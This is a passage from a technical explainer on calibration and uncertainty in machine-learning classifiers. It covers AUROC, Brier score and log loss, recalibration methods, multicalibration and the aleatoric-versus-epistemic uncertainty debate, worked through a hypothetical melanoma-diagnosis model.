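The dummy lacks discrimination, the ability of an uncertainty estimate to rank wrong predictions as less certain than right ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The 75 correct and 25 incorrect predictions in the table form 1,875 pairs. The correct prediction has higher confidence in 963 pairs and the same confidence in 589, so the AUROC is (963 + 294.5) / 1,875, or about 0.67. Constant confidence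 would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If the model had stated 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 instead of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, the AUROC would still be 0.67, but the ECE would be 0.285. Many papers instead use AUROC to test whether patients with melanoma get higher melanoma probabilities than patients without it. A good result on that test does not guarantee that low confidence will identify the model's mistakes.

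### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty based on the stated probabilities and the outcome. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. The two most common proper rules are the Brier score and log loss.

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose that a patient's true chance of melanoma is 0.35 and the model states q. The expected penalty is

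0.35 × (1 − q)² + 0.65 × q² = (q − 0.35)² + 0.2275

The first term on the right is zero only when q is 0.35, so exaggerating or being too cautious cannot improve the expected score. The remaining 0.2275 comes from the uncertainty of the outcome itself.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, and it penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does. If the model gave melanoma a probability of 0.03 for patient A and 0.35 for patient B, and both turned out to have it, the log losses would be 3.5 and 1.05. Log loss is infinite when the true diagnosis was given a probability of zero, whereas the Brier score has an upper limit. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) ranks methods by the Brier score for this reason. Log loss may still be better for a clinic that is especially worried about ruling out a cancer that is there.

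The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and a standard decomposition separates them:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

- The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. For the 100 predictions, it is 0.5 × 0.09² + 0.3 × 0.05² = 0.0048.
- Resolution measures how much the accuracy of each group differs from the overall accuracy of 0.75. It is 0.5 × 0.11² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.0148. Higher is better.
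- Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. It is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

The total is 0.1775. A model with the same labels that always stated a confidence of 0.75 would have a calibration term of zero, but its resolution would also be zero and its Brier score would be 0.1875, which is worse than the miscalibrated model's. Correcting the miscalibrated model's confidences to 0.86, 0.70 and 0.55 would lower its score only to 0.1727. Any larger improvement would require separating right and wrong predictions more sharply, which might take a better model or more informative measurements.

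### Recalibrating a fixed model

Recalibration can often correct miscalibration without retraining the model. It learns a function that turns the model's stated probabilities into more accurate ones. This requires only the model's outputs for some past patients and their confirmed diagnoses, so it works on any black-box model that outputs its scores. These patients must not come from the training data, because a model usually fits its training cases better than new ones and would seem less overconfident on them than it is on new patients. They should also resemble the patients the model will see in use.

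Temperature scaling is the simplest method. It divides every raw score by the same positive number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + exp(z₃ / T))

The developer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out patients. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them less even. With T = 2, patient A's probabilities change from 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.78, 0.14 and 0.08. If the raw scores are unavailable, raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same probabilities as dividing the raw scores by T.

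Dividing the raw scores by a positive number T keeps them in the same order, so the top label and the model's accuracy don't change. With two labels, the ranking of patients by confidence also stays the same, which is why *Safety-Flag* (2026), a study of language models that moderate content, recommends testing calibration and error ranking separately. With three or more labels, the ranking can change. For example, suppose one patient's probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another's are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. T = 0.5 raises the first patient's top probability to 0.51 and the second's to 0.67.

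Temperature scaling can't fix a model that overestimates the risk of melanoma for everyone. In the two-label version of the skin-lesion model, a score of 0 means a probability of 0.5 at any temperature. Platt scaling, which was designed for yes-or-no predictions, also adds a shift. It replaces the score z with az + b, choosing a and b to minimise log loss on the held-out patients. If a is 0.8 and b is −0.5, patient B's score falls from −0.6 to −0.98 and the probability of melanoma falls from 0.35 to 0.27. The shift can move a patient's probability across 0.5 and change the label.

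Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It fits a rising step function to the outcomes. Suppose five held-out patients, in order of increasing score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means melanoma. The second outcome is higher than the third, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.5, which gives the probabilities 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With so few patients, the method assigns some scores a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and a single future patient with the opposite outcome would make the log loss infinite.

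The three methods need different amounts of labelled data. Temperature scaling estimates one number and can work with a fairly small held-out set. Platt scaling estimates two numbers and needs enough patients both with and without melanoma. Isotonic regression needs many patients across the whole range of scores, since each step in the fitted function depends only on outcomes at nearby scores. For three diagnoses, the developer can fit one function per diagnosis and rescale the results, which may change the top label. Guo and colleagues' held-out sets ranged from 872 film-review excerpts to 25,000 photographs.

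More flexible methods can overfit the held-out set. Matrix scaling, which lets every raw score affect every label's new score, has 12 adjustable numbers for three diagnoses but 10,100 for the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, it increased the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%. But Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments and found that a version of matrix scaling with penalties adapted to the number of cases and labels performed best on average for problems with more than two labels.

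The results also show why the ECE alone is a poor guide to recalibration. Methods that assign one probability to each bin did well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score, because they erased differences between cases in the same bin. Smooth functions, including Platt scaling applied to raw scores, did better. Recalibration helped image models most. For older types of model on tabular data with two possible outcomes, no method consistently beat leaving the probabilities alone.

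Manokhin and Grønhaug were less positive about Platt scaling, which improved log loss in only 49.8% of their cases, although the average change was a 9.8% improvement. Isotonic regression slightly worsened log loss on average. Some of the strongest models, including CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, did better without recalibration. Setting aside patients for recalibration left fewer for training, which may partly explain the worse results. A developer should therefore compare the Brier score or log loss before and after recalibration on a third set of patients, and keep the original probabilities if they score better.

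### Are neural networks overconfident?

Guo and colleagues' paper is the main source of the belief that modern neural networks are overconfident. They compared LeNet, a small network design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. ResNet was more accurate but much too confident, with an ECE of 16.5% compared with LeNet's 4.9%.

Their explanation is that training minimises log loss, and once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident about them. The extra confidence is not justified on new cases. During one training run, log loss on the test pictures rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities got worse. Calibration also tended to be worse in deeper and wider networks and in those with less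 weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors caused the problem.

Later studies do not support a general rule that newer or more accurate networks are more overconfident. Minderer and colleagues examined 180 image classifiers and found that some of the most accurate designs of 2021 were among the best calibrated, even after temperature scaling of all the models. These included the Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Larger versions of a given design tended to be slightly less well calibrated. But increasing one network's pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images left its ECE, after temperature scaling, at about 0.0185. Neither size nor the amount of data fully explained the differences between designs.

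Hekler and colleagues found underconfidence in newer networks. Temperature scaling corrected most of ConvNeXt's calibration error by adjusting a single number, reducing its ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. The pattern was different on medical images, including 10,015 pictures of skin lesions, where ConvNeXt and the older ResNet were both better calibrated than the transformers. Results from everyday photographs are therefore not a safe guide to a dermatology model.

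Two medical studies from 2026 also found underconfidence. In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, a study on classifying cervical cells, the best temperatures were below 1. Scaling improved the Brier score by 35% to 53% and left accuracy unchanged. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* reports temperatures of 0.75 to 0.82 for two chest X-ray networks. A temperature below 1 makes wrong predictions more confident as well as right ones, as happened when the researchers applied those temperatures to X-rays from another source.

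The closest evidence for a model that uses recorded measurements comes from *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 models on 160 classification data sets. Eleven were tabular foundation models, networks pretrained to make predictions from new tables of data without further training. Their median ECE ranged from 0.018 to 0.027, compared with 0.029 to 0.045 for conventional methods. These errors are fairly small, and part of them is probably due to chance, because some of the test sets had only about 100 cases. But each model had an ECE of roughly 0.05 or more on a quarter of the data sets.

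Zhao and colleagues found that calibration tended to be worse when cases with similar features had different labels. A skin-lesion model would have this problem if early melanomas and harmless moles had similar diameters and borders. Testing a model on the clinic's own patients is a much better way to judge its calibration than looking at the age of its design.

### Calibration within subgroups

Even a test on the clinic's own patients can miss a serious failure. Suppose that 100 patients receive a melanoma probability of 0.35 and that 35 of them have melanoma. The model looks perfectly calibrated at this probability. But 34 of the 80 patients over 40 have melanoma, a frequency of 0.425, compared with only 1 of the 20 younger patients, a frequency of 0.05. Patient B is 35 and patient C is 80, so a probability of 0.35 is much too high for B and somewhat too low for C.

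Checking a few broad groups separately may not solve this problem, because it can also occur within each group. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give the example of a lender that assigns every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole, but its most creditworthy members miss out on loans they would have repaid.

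Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose multicalibration, which requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap. For example, one could contain patients under 40, another those with lesions wider than 8 mm, and a third those who meet both conditions. The collection might include every group that a combination of four features or a small decision tree can define.

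The method for achieving this starts with any set of predictions and repeats three steps:

1. Search for a group, and a level of stated probability within it, where the average prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than a chosen tolerance.
2. Move the predictions for those patients towards the observed frequency.
3. Search again, and stop when no such group remains.

In the example, the method would lower the probability for the 20 younger patients and raise it for the 80 older ones. Each sufficiently large correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities on average, so the process must eventually stop. For the same reason, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, measured by squared distance from the true probabilities, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved. This is an advantage over some other fairness requirements, such as equal error rates across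 groups, which can conflict with accurate prediction when the groups have different risks.

The main drawback is the amount of data needed. Estimating a frequency near 0.35 to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 350 patients. If a group makes up a tenth of the clinic's patients and a tenth of that group receives probabilities near 0.35, the developer needs about 35,000 patients to find those 350. Searching the data repeatedly raises this number further, because the method may start to correct chance patterns.

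Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest bound on the number of cases needed grows in proportion to

log|C| / (α⁶γ⁶)

where |C| is the number of groups, α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Adding groups is cheap, since going from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the bound. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 64, as does halving the tolerance. They also prove a better bound, so these figures overstate what the method needs, but small groups and strict tolerances remain expensive. Hullman and colleagues consider the data requirements impractical for problems with even a moderately large number of labels, which would probably include a model with 419 skin conditions.

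Multicalibration also protects only groups that the recorded features can identify. The skin-lesion model's features don't include skin tone. If the model overestimates the risk for patients with darker skin and underestimates it for those with lighter skin, a search over diameter, border irregularity and age may not reveal the error. To check, the clinic would have to record skin tone for at least a sample of patients.

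## Randomness in the world and ignorance in the model

Even if a 0.35 chance of melanoma is well calibrated, we can't tell from it whether more or better data would have given the patient a more definite answer. Researchers therefore often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea* (dice), is attributed to randomness in the outcome given the recorded inputs. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, is attributed to what the model has not learned, as with the melanoma score built from only 50 records.

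### Two coins with the same probability

A gambler has two coins. One is certainly fair. The gambler knows nothing about the other and considers every bias equally plausible, from always tails to always heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both coins. For the unknown coin, this is the average over every possible chance of heads, α:

∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2

The uncertainty about the fair coin is entirely aleatoric, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. The unknown coin also involves epistemic uncertainty, which observing tosses reduces. If both coins land heads ten times in a row, the probability of another head stays at 0.5 for the fair coin but rises to 11/12, or about 0.92, for the unknown one. Some questions involve only epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of whether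 the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, which anyone can look up in a dictionary.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the two coins to show that a single probability cannot distinguish randomness from ignorance. The integral gives the average bias but not the spread around it. To tell the coins apart, the gambler needs either a distribution over the bias, called a second-order distribution, or a prediction about more than one toss. The chance of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin but 1/3 for the unknown one, because the average of α² is 1/3.

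The melanoma scores built from 50 and 50,000 records differ in the same way. If only the weight for border irregularity is uncertain, the 95% range around patient B's 0.35 is about 0.14 to 0.65 with 50 records and 0.35 to 0.36 with 50,000.

### Dividing the entropy

The most common way to measure the two kinds of uncertainty starts with several models that all fit the data reasonably well. They might be an ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same task whose disagreement researchers read as uncertainty. If pᵢ is the predictive distribution of model i, and p̄ is the average of all N distributions, then

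H(p̄) = (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average of the models' entropies. Researchers treat it as aleatoric because, if one of the models is right, this uncertainty would remain even after we learned which one. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model. Researchers treat it as epistemic because it measures how much we would learn, on average, about which model is right by seeing the true outcome.

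Suppose two models each assign heads a probability of 0.5. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Each model's own entropy is also 0.69, so the mutual information is 0. Now suppose the models assign heads probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The average is still 0.5 and the total still 0.69, but each model is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.06, so the mutual information is about 0.64. A single toss would almost settle which model is right, since a head would raise the probability of the 0.99 model from 0.5 to 0.99.

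The same calculation works for the unknown coin if we treat each possible bias as a model. A trick coin with either two heads or two tails is the extreme case.

| State of knowledge | Probability of heads | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, or two models at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unknown coin, every bias equally plausible | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
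| Two models at 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Trick coin, two heads or two tails | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

For patient B, two hypothetical models might give melanoma probabilities of 0.65 and 0.05, which average 0.35. The total entropy for "melanoma or not" is 0.65, of which 0.42 is expected entropy and 0.22 is mutual information (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). If both models gave 0.35, the total entropy would still be 0.65, but all of it would count as aleatoric.

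### What the distinction is for

A doctor who must decide today whether to biopsy patient B's lesion may not need to know which kind of uncertainty the 0.35 reflects. Bayesians often use this argument against separating the two kinds, according to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who reply that people can often refuse to decide, delay the decision or reduce the uncertainty first.

In those cases the split is supposed to show what to do. If models disagree about patient B because the training data include few similar patients, the developer should collect more records of such patients. If the models agree on a probability of 0.35, more records of the same kind will not help, and the clinic could measure something new, such as whether the lesion has changed recently. If no affordable measurement helps, the clinic has to accept the risk and choose a policy, such as a biopsy for everyone above a certain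 probability.

This advice is only as reliable as the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The amount of each depends on which models the developer considers and which features the clinic records.

### Straight and curved boundaries

Sokol and Hüllermeier compare straight and curved boundaries, as Hüllermeier had done earlier with Waegeman. An invented example with a single feature puts the comparison into numbers. In the records, every 3 mm lesion is a mole, every 6 mm lesion is a melanoma, and there are no 9 mm lesions. A linear classifier with one feature has a single cutoff. To fit the records, the cutoff must lie between 3 and 6 mm with melanoma above it, so every linear classifier that fits them will label a 9 mm lesion a melanoma.

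A quadratic classifier can have two cutoffs. Some quadratic classifiers that fit the records have an upper cutoff between 6 and 9 mm, so they label the 9 mm lesion a mole, while others label it a melanoma. If the developer gives the two groups equal weight, the total uncertainty about the lesion's label is 0.69 nats. All of it is epistemic, because each classifier gives its label a probability of 1.

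Then thousands of new records arrive, with equal numbers of 3, 6 and 9 mm lesions, and all the 9 mm lesions are moles. The quadratic model fits this pattern perfectly. A linear model's score can only rise or fall steadily with diameter, and the linear model with the lowest log loss gives every lesion a 1/3 chance of melanoma, whatever its diameter. Retrained versions would also give 1/3, so the decomposition counts all 0.64 nats of entropy as aleatoric, even though diameter completely determines the outcome in these records.

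| Uncertainty about a 9 mm lesion | Linear models | Quadratic models |
|---|---|---|
| No records at 9 mm | 0 | 0.69, all epistemic |
| Thousands of records at each width | 0.64, all aleatoric | 0 |

Researchers disagree about what to call the linear model's 0.64. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, discusses a similar case of a linear model fitted to data from a curve. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the risk that the best model in the chosen class would still have with unlimited data, so they would call the 0.64 aleatoric. Others reserve the word for variation that no model could remove without more features, so they would not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman classify uncertainty from a poor choice of model class as epistemic and call it model uncertainty. They distinguish it from approximation uncertainty, which is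 doubt about how close the trained model is to the best one in its class.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a flexible model such as a neural network can represent almost any relationship, so model uncertainty nearly disappears. Approximation uncertainty then tends to be high, especially where data are sparse. Flexible models also share assumptions about which outcomes are possible, and separating randomness from ignorance does not reveal when the right answer, such as a wart, is missing from the list of diagnoses. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) treats doubts about whether a model has suitable variables and categories as a third kind of uncertainty.

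### How a new feature changes the split

Suppose a developer has unlimited records with the three original features, and exactly 35 in 100 patients with patient B's measurements have melanoma. All well-trained models predict 0.35, so all 0.65 nats of uncertainty are aleatoric. The nurse then starts asking whether the lesion has changed in the past six months. Half of these patients say yes, and 65 in 100 of them have melanoma, compared with 5 in 100 of the rest. The average entropy falls from 0.65 to 0.42 nats, so the answers remove 0.22 nats of supposedly irreducible uncertainty.

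The two disagreeing models also gave probabilities of 0.65 and 0.05. In that example, the missing knowledge was which model was right, and the 0.22 nats are classed as epistemic in the decomposition. Here, the missing knowledge is a fact about the patient that nobody had recorded, and the same 0.22 nats are classed as aleatoric until someone adds that fact as a feature.

When a feature is new, the developer has few records that include it, so models may disagree about its effect. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that adding features generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty. In their view, the two terms have a clear meaning only relative to a fixed set of inputs, outcomes, candidate models and data sources.

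Even a coin toss is random only relative to what the observer measures. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is still useful. A developer who has settled on three features can ask whether more records would help, as long as nobody takes the answer to be a permanent fact about melanoma.

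### Two words for many quantities

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, make a more basic criticism, which is that researchers use two words for too many different quantities. They find at least four meanings of "aleatoric uncertainty":

- the entropy that a model's prediction would still have after unlimited data
- the randomness in the process that generated the training data
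- the randomness in the data used to evaluate the model
- the expected entropy in the decomposition above

These quantities can be equal, but they differ for the linear model of lesion widths. The entropy of its prediction is 0.64 no matter how much data it gets, while the training outcomes have zero entropy once the diameter is known.

"Epistemic uncertainty" also has several meanings. It can refer to the fall in entropy that unlimited data would bring, the mutual information, or the spread of plausible values for a model's parameters. Uncertainty about the parameters can exist without affecting any prediction. For example, if a clinic recorded each diameter in both millimetres and centimetres, no amount of data could determine how a linear model should divide the weight between the two measurements. Every division that fits the data would give the same probabilities.

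Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting instead from a decision and a loss function, which measures how bad each combination of action and outcome is. The uncertainty is then the lowest expected loss of any available action, calculated with the model's own probabilities. This is the variance when the task is to predict a number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the task is to state probabilities and the loss is log loss.

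Suppose that a biopsy carries a loss of 1 and a missed melanoma a loss of 10, in invented units. Sending patient B home has an expected loss of 3.5, so the best action is a biopsy and the uncertainty is 1. After the question about recent change, patients with a melanoma probability of 0.65 would still get a biopsy, with a loss of 1, but patients at 0.05 would go home, with an expected loss of 0.5. The average is 0.75, so the question reduces the uncertainty by 0.25. A different question might divide patients into equal groups at 0.45 and 0.25. That would lower the average entropy slightly, from 0.65 to 0.63, but both groups would still need a biopsy, so the uncertainty by the clinic's measure would stay at 1.

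In this approach, the reducible part of the uncertainty is the expected fall in loss after unlimited further data. To define it, a developer must specify the loss function, the learning method and the policy for acquiring data. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate this in practice, and recommend estimating the benefit of a realistic amount of data instead. That estimate can still be wrong, because it relies on the model to simulate data it has not seen.

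They also show that mutual information can be a poor estimate of how far entropy would fall with unlimited data, even in very simple simulations. It is still useful for choosing which cases to label for training. In their experiments, choosing cases with high mutual information led to better models than choosing cases with high total entropy. They attribute this to mutual information tracking what the next observation would reveal about the parameters more closely than it tracks the long-run fall in uncertainty, though they do not claim that this always holds.

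Sale and colleagues recently defended the original distinction, blaming its alleged failures on particular mathematical frameworks (cited in Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026, *Subjective Risk Decomposition*). The two coins support this defence, since ten heads in a row should change the prediction for only one of them, even if the difference is hard to measure. Alamri and colleagues take a position closer to Bickford Smith's, deriving many existing measures from a choice of model and loss function. Their derivation includes a third term, which a split score leaves out, for the gap between the model and reality. This term generally cannot be calculated from predictions alone.

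### Maximal and minimal uncertainty at once

The trick coin shows how far definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that has narrowed the chance of an outcome to either 0 or 1. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models would call it maximal here. The mutual information, which measures that disagreement, is 0.69 nats, the highest possible value for two outcomes.

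Other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible. Under axioms that Wimmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, it must be close to its minimum when the learner has ruled out every chance except 0 and 1. It would be highest for the unknown coin, which has a mutual information of only 0.19. A third group measures epistemic uncertainty by how much training data lies near the input, so they could not assign a value without knowing that amount.

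Both definitions are reasonable. Mutual information measures how much the next toss would reveal, and a single toss reveals everything about the trick coin. The number of plausible models reflects how much remains to be ruled out, and it would take hundreds of tosses to estimate the unknown coin's bias to within a few percentage points. The researchers agree about both coins but disagree about which property the term should refer to.

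Switching to another formula does not resolve this conflict. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) objects to mutual information partly because it is not largest under complete ignorance. It uses variance instead:

total variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

For models at 0.99 and 0.01, the total variance of 0.25 splits into 0.01 aleatoric and 0.24 epistemic. Epistemic variance is higher for the trick coin (0.25) than for the unknown coin (1/12, or about 0.08), the same order that mutual information gives, although the paper states that splitting variance this way avoids the problems with mutual information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already noted that variance is not largest when every bias is equally plausible.

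Kirchhof and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses the two terms define them and say what the estimates are for. They also propose other categories of uncertainty for language-model agents, but accept that the old terms remain useful in training, particularly for choosing new cases to label.

### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce

Textbook definitions usually describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition can contradict the standard measure, mutual information. The proof uses a very small prediction problem:

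1. A fair coin toss sets a hidden bit J to 0 or 1. J then stays fixed.
2. The input can take two values. When the input is 0, each outcome is a separate fair coin flip that has nothing to do with J. When the input is 1, the outcome always equals J.
3. All the training data have an input of 0, but the model must predict the outcome for an input of 1.

A hospital with records only for adults might face a similar problem. Suppose a certain kind of mark is malignant in half of the adults who have it. In children it is either always malignant or always harmless, but nobody knows which. A doctor then sees the mark on a child.

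The adult records are coin flips whichever value J has, so they provide no evidence about J. After a million records, J still has a 0.5 chance of being 1. The outcome for the child equals J, so the total uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Anyone who knew J could predict the outcome with certainty, so the aleatoric part is zero, and the mutual information between J and the outcome is ln 2. One observation of a child with the mark would reveal J and reduce the uncertainty to zero.

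Young calls this the non-partition theorem because some uncertainty, such as the uncertainty about the child, is neither aleatoric nor reducible by more training data.

The inconsistency theorem follows directly. It states that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both of these conditions:

- Epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual-information term.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

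The first condition implies that all the uncertainty about the child is epistemic, and the second implies that none of it is. The uncertainty would then have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric term is zero, which is a contradiction.

Young proposes three categories instead of two. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if J were known. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty would disappear with more data from the same source, and mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty only with data from a different source. In a noisier version of the problem, outcomes for an input of 1 match J only 90% of the time. The total uncertainty of 0.69 nats is then 0.33 aleatoric, 0 sample-reducible and 0.37 mechanism-reducible. More adult records would leave the 0.37 unchanged, but ten observations of children would be expected to reduce it to 0.006 or less.

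More data can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Suppose J and the outcome are independent fair coin flips, and a sensor shows only whether they match. The predicted probability of heads is 0.5 both before and after someone reads the sensor, so the total uncertainty stays at 0.69 nats. Before the reading, knowing J would not help to predict the outcome, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. After the reading, anyone who knew J could work out the outcome, so all of it is epistemic.

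One reply is that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same data. On that reading, the uncertainty is reducible because one observation of a child would reduce it, and the contradiction disappears. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly define epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty an experiment could reduce. They accept that what counts as epistemic therefore depends on which experiments are available.

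Young anticipates this reply and argues that it concedes the main point, because whether an uncertainty is reducible then depends on how data are acquired as well as on the uncertainty itself. Young also argues that many practical systems rely on the narrower meaning. For example, some automatically respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more cases from the usual source, and researchers often validate an estimate by showing that it shrinks as the data set grows. This seems a fair criticism of those practices. But it does not refute researchers who state which data they have in mind, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already asked what "reducible" means.

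The exact contradiction also requires that the training data contain no relevant cases at all. If even a small share η of the records have an input of 1, the expected uncertainty after n records in the noiseless problem is

ln 2 × (1 − η)ⁿ

The expected uncertainty eventually falls to zero, so the textbook definition holds in the long run. But if one record in 10,000 is for a child, it is still 0.63 nats after 1,000 records and 0.25 after 10,000. A hospital with a fixed budget could spend most of it on adult records and learn almost nothing about children.

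Young adds that a model in this position would pass every calibration test. That is true on average over many such problems, because J equals 1 in half of them and the model predicts 0.5. In a single hospital, however, the children with the mark would all have the same outcome, so a calibration test on them would show that 0.5 is wrong. That test would require the observations that the training data lack.

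### What a split score can support

High mutual information for patient B means that the models under consideration disagree about this patient. That is a good reason to ask a doctor to look again, and it suggests that confirmed diagnoses for similar patients would help show which models are wrong. Another 10,000 records from the same clinic might not help, so the developer should first check whether that clinic sees patients like B.

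Low mutual information means only that the models agree. They may agree because the data are enough to determine the prediction, or because they all lack the same feature or have the same overly simple form. A high aleatoric score is therefore weak evidence that a clinic must accept the risk. Before drawing that conclusion, the developer can try a more flexible model and ask doctors which unrecorded facts they would want to know.

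The sizes of the two parts should also be interpreted with caution, because both are calculated from the same predictions. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates from many methods had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. If two scores put patients in nearly the same order, the second adds little to the first. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a better result for a model built to learn the two parts separately. The model's epistemic scores tracked wrong predictions, while its aleatoric scores tracked ambiguous inputs and were almost the same for right and wrong predictions. Some models can therefore separate the two parts, but a developer has to test whether a particular model does.

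Small scores are especially hard to interpret. Suppose four of five models give patient A no chance of melanoma and the fifth gives 0.10. The average is 0.02 and the total entropy is 0.098, of which 0.065 counts as aleatoric and 0.033 as epistemic, even though the models' disagreement is the only reason for concern. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) prove that, with two labels, no other set of five predictions with the same total entropy could have a larger epistemic share. They warn against treating the two parts as independent when the aleatoric part is below ln 2 divided by the number of models, which is 0.14 for five models.

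Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, so this limit affects them more. In Christensen and colleagues' image experiments, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks, and the aleatoric score often detected unfamiliar kinds of images better than the epistemic score did. A low epistemic share in a large network is therefore not good evidence that the network has learned all it can. Young also questions whether disagreement within an ensemble tracks mutual information at all.

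A more direct way to find out whether more data would help is to train the model on a quarter, a half and all of the records, and compare the log loss on the same held-out patients each time. If the loss is still falling, more records of the same kind will probably help. If it has levelled off, the developer can run a small trial with a new feature or with patients from another clinic. The developer should also compare the loss separately for rare groups, such as children, because the overall average can level off while the model has learned almost nothing about them.

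## Uncertainty from disagreement between models

What the disagreement between several models means depends on how the developer obtained them.

### Averaging over every plausible model

The ideal Bayesian method keeps every model that could explain the past records, weights each by its plausibility given those records, and averages their predictions. Suppose the only candidates are the two models that gave patient B melanoma probabilities of 0.65 and 0.05, and they are equally plausible. Then another patient with the same measurements turns out to have melanoma. The first model gave this outcome 13 times the probability that the second did, so its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.05), or 0.93. The average for patient B rises from 0.35 to 0.61.

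Every possible setting of a neural network's weights counts as a separate model, so the average becomes an integral, known as the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here x is the patient's measurements, y the diagnosis, D the training data and θ one setting of all the weights. The first factor is the prediction of the model with those weights. The second, the posterior, is how plausible that model is given the data. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(D | θ) p(θ), which is how well the model fits the data times how plausible it was beforehand (the prior).

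Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network of realistic size. The two-label melanoma score has four adjustable numbers, so a computer can try 100 values of each, which makes 100 million combinations. A network with a million weights would need 100 to the power of a million combinations. Algebra gives an exact answer for some simple models, but a network's output depends on its weights in too complicated a way for that. The answer would also depend on the prior, which for network weights is usually chosen for convenience and doesn't reflect anyone's real belief.

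In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a small number of models, M:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, θₘ)

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) describes the models being compared as random draws from a distribution over weights. The main methods differ in how they make these draws.

### Four ways to get several models

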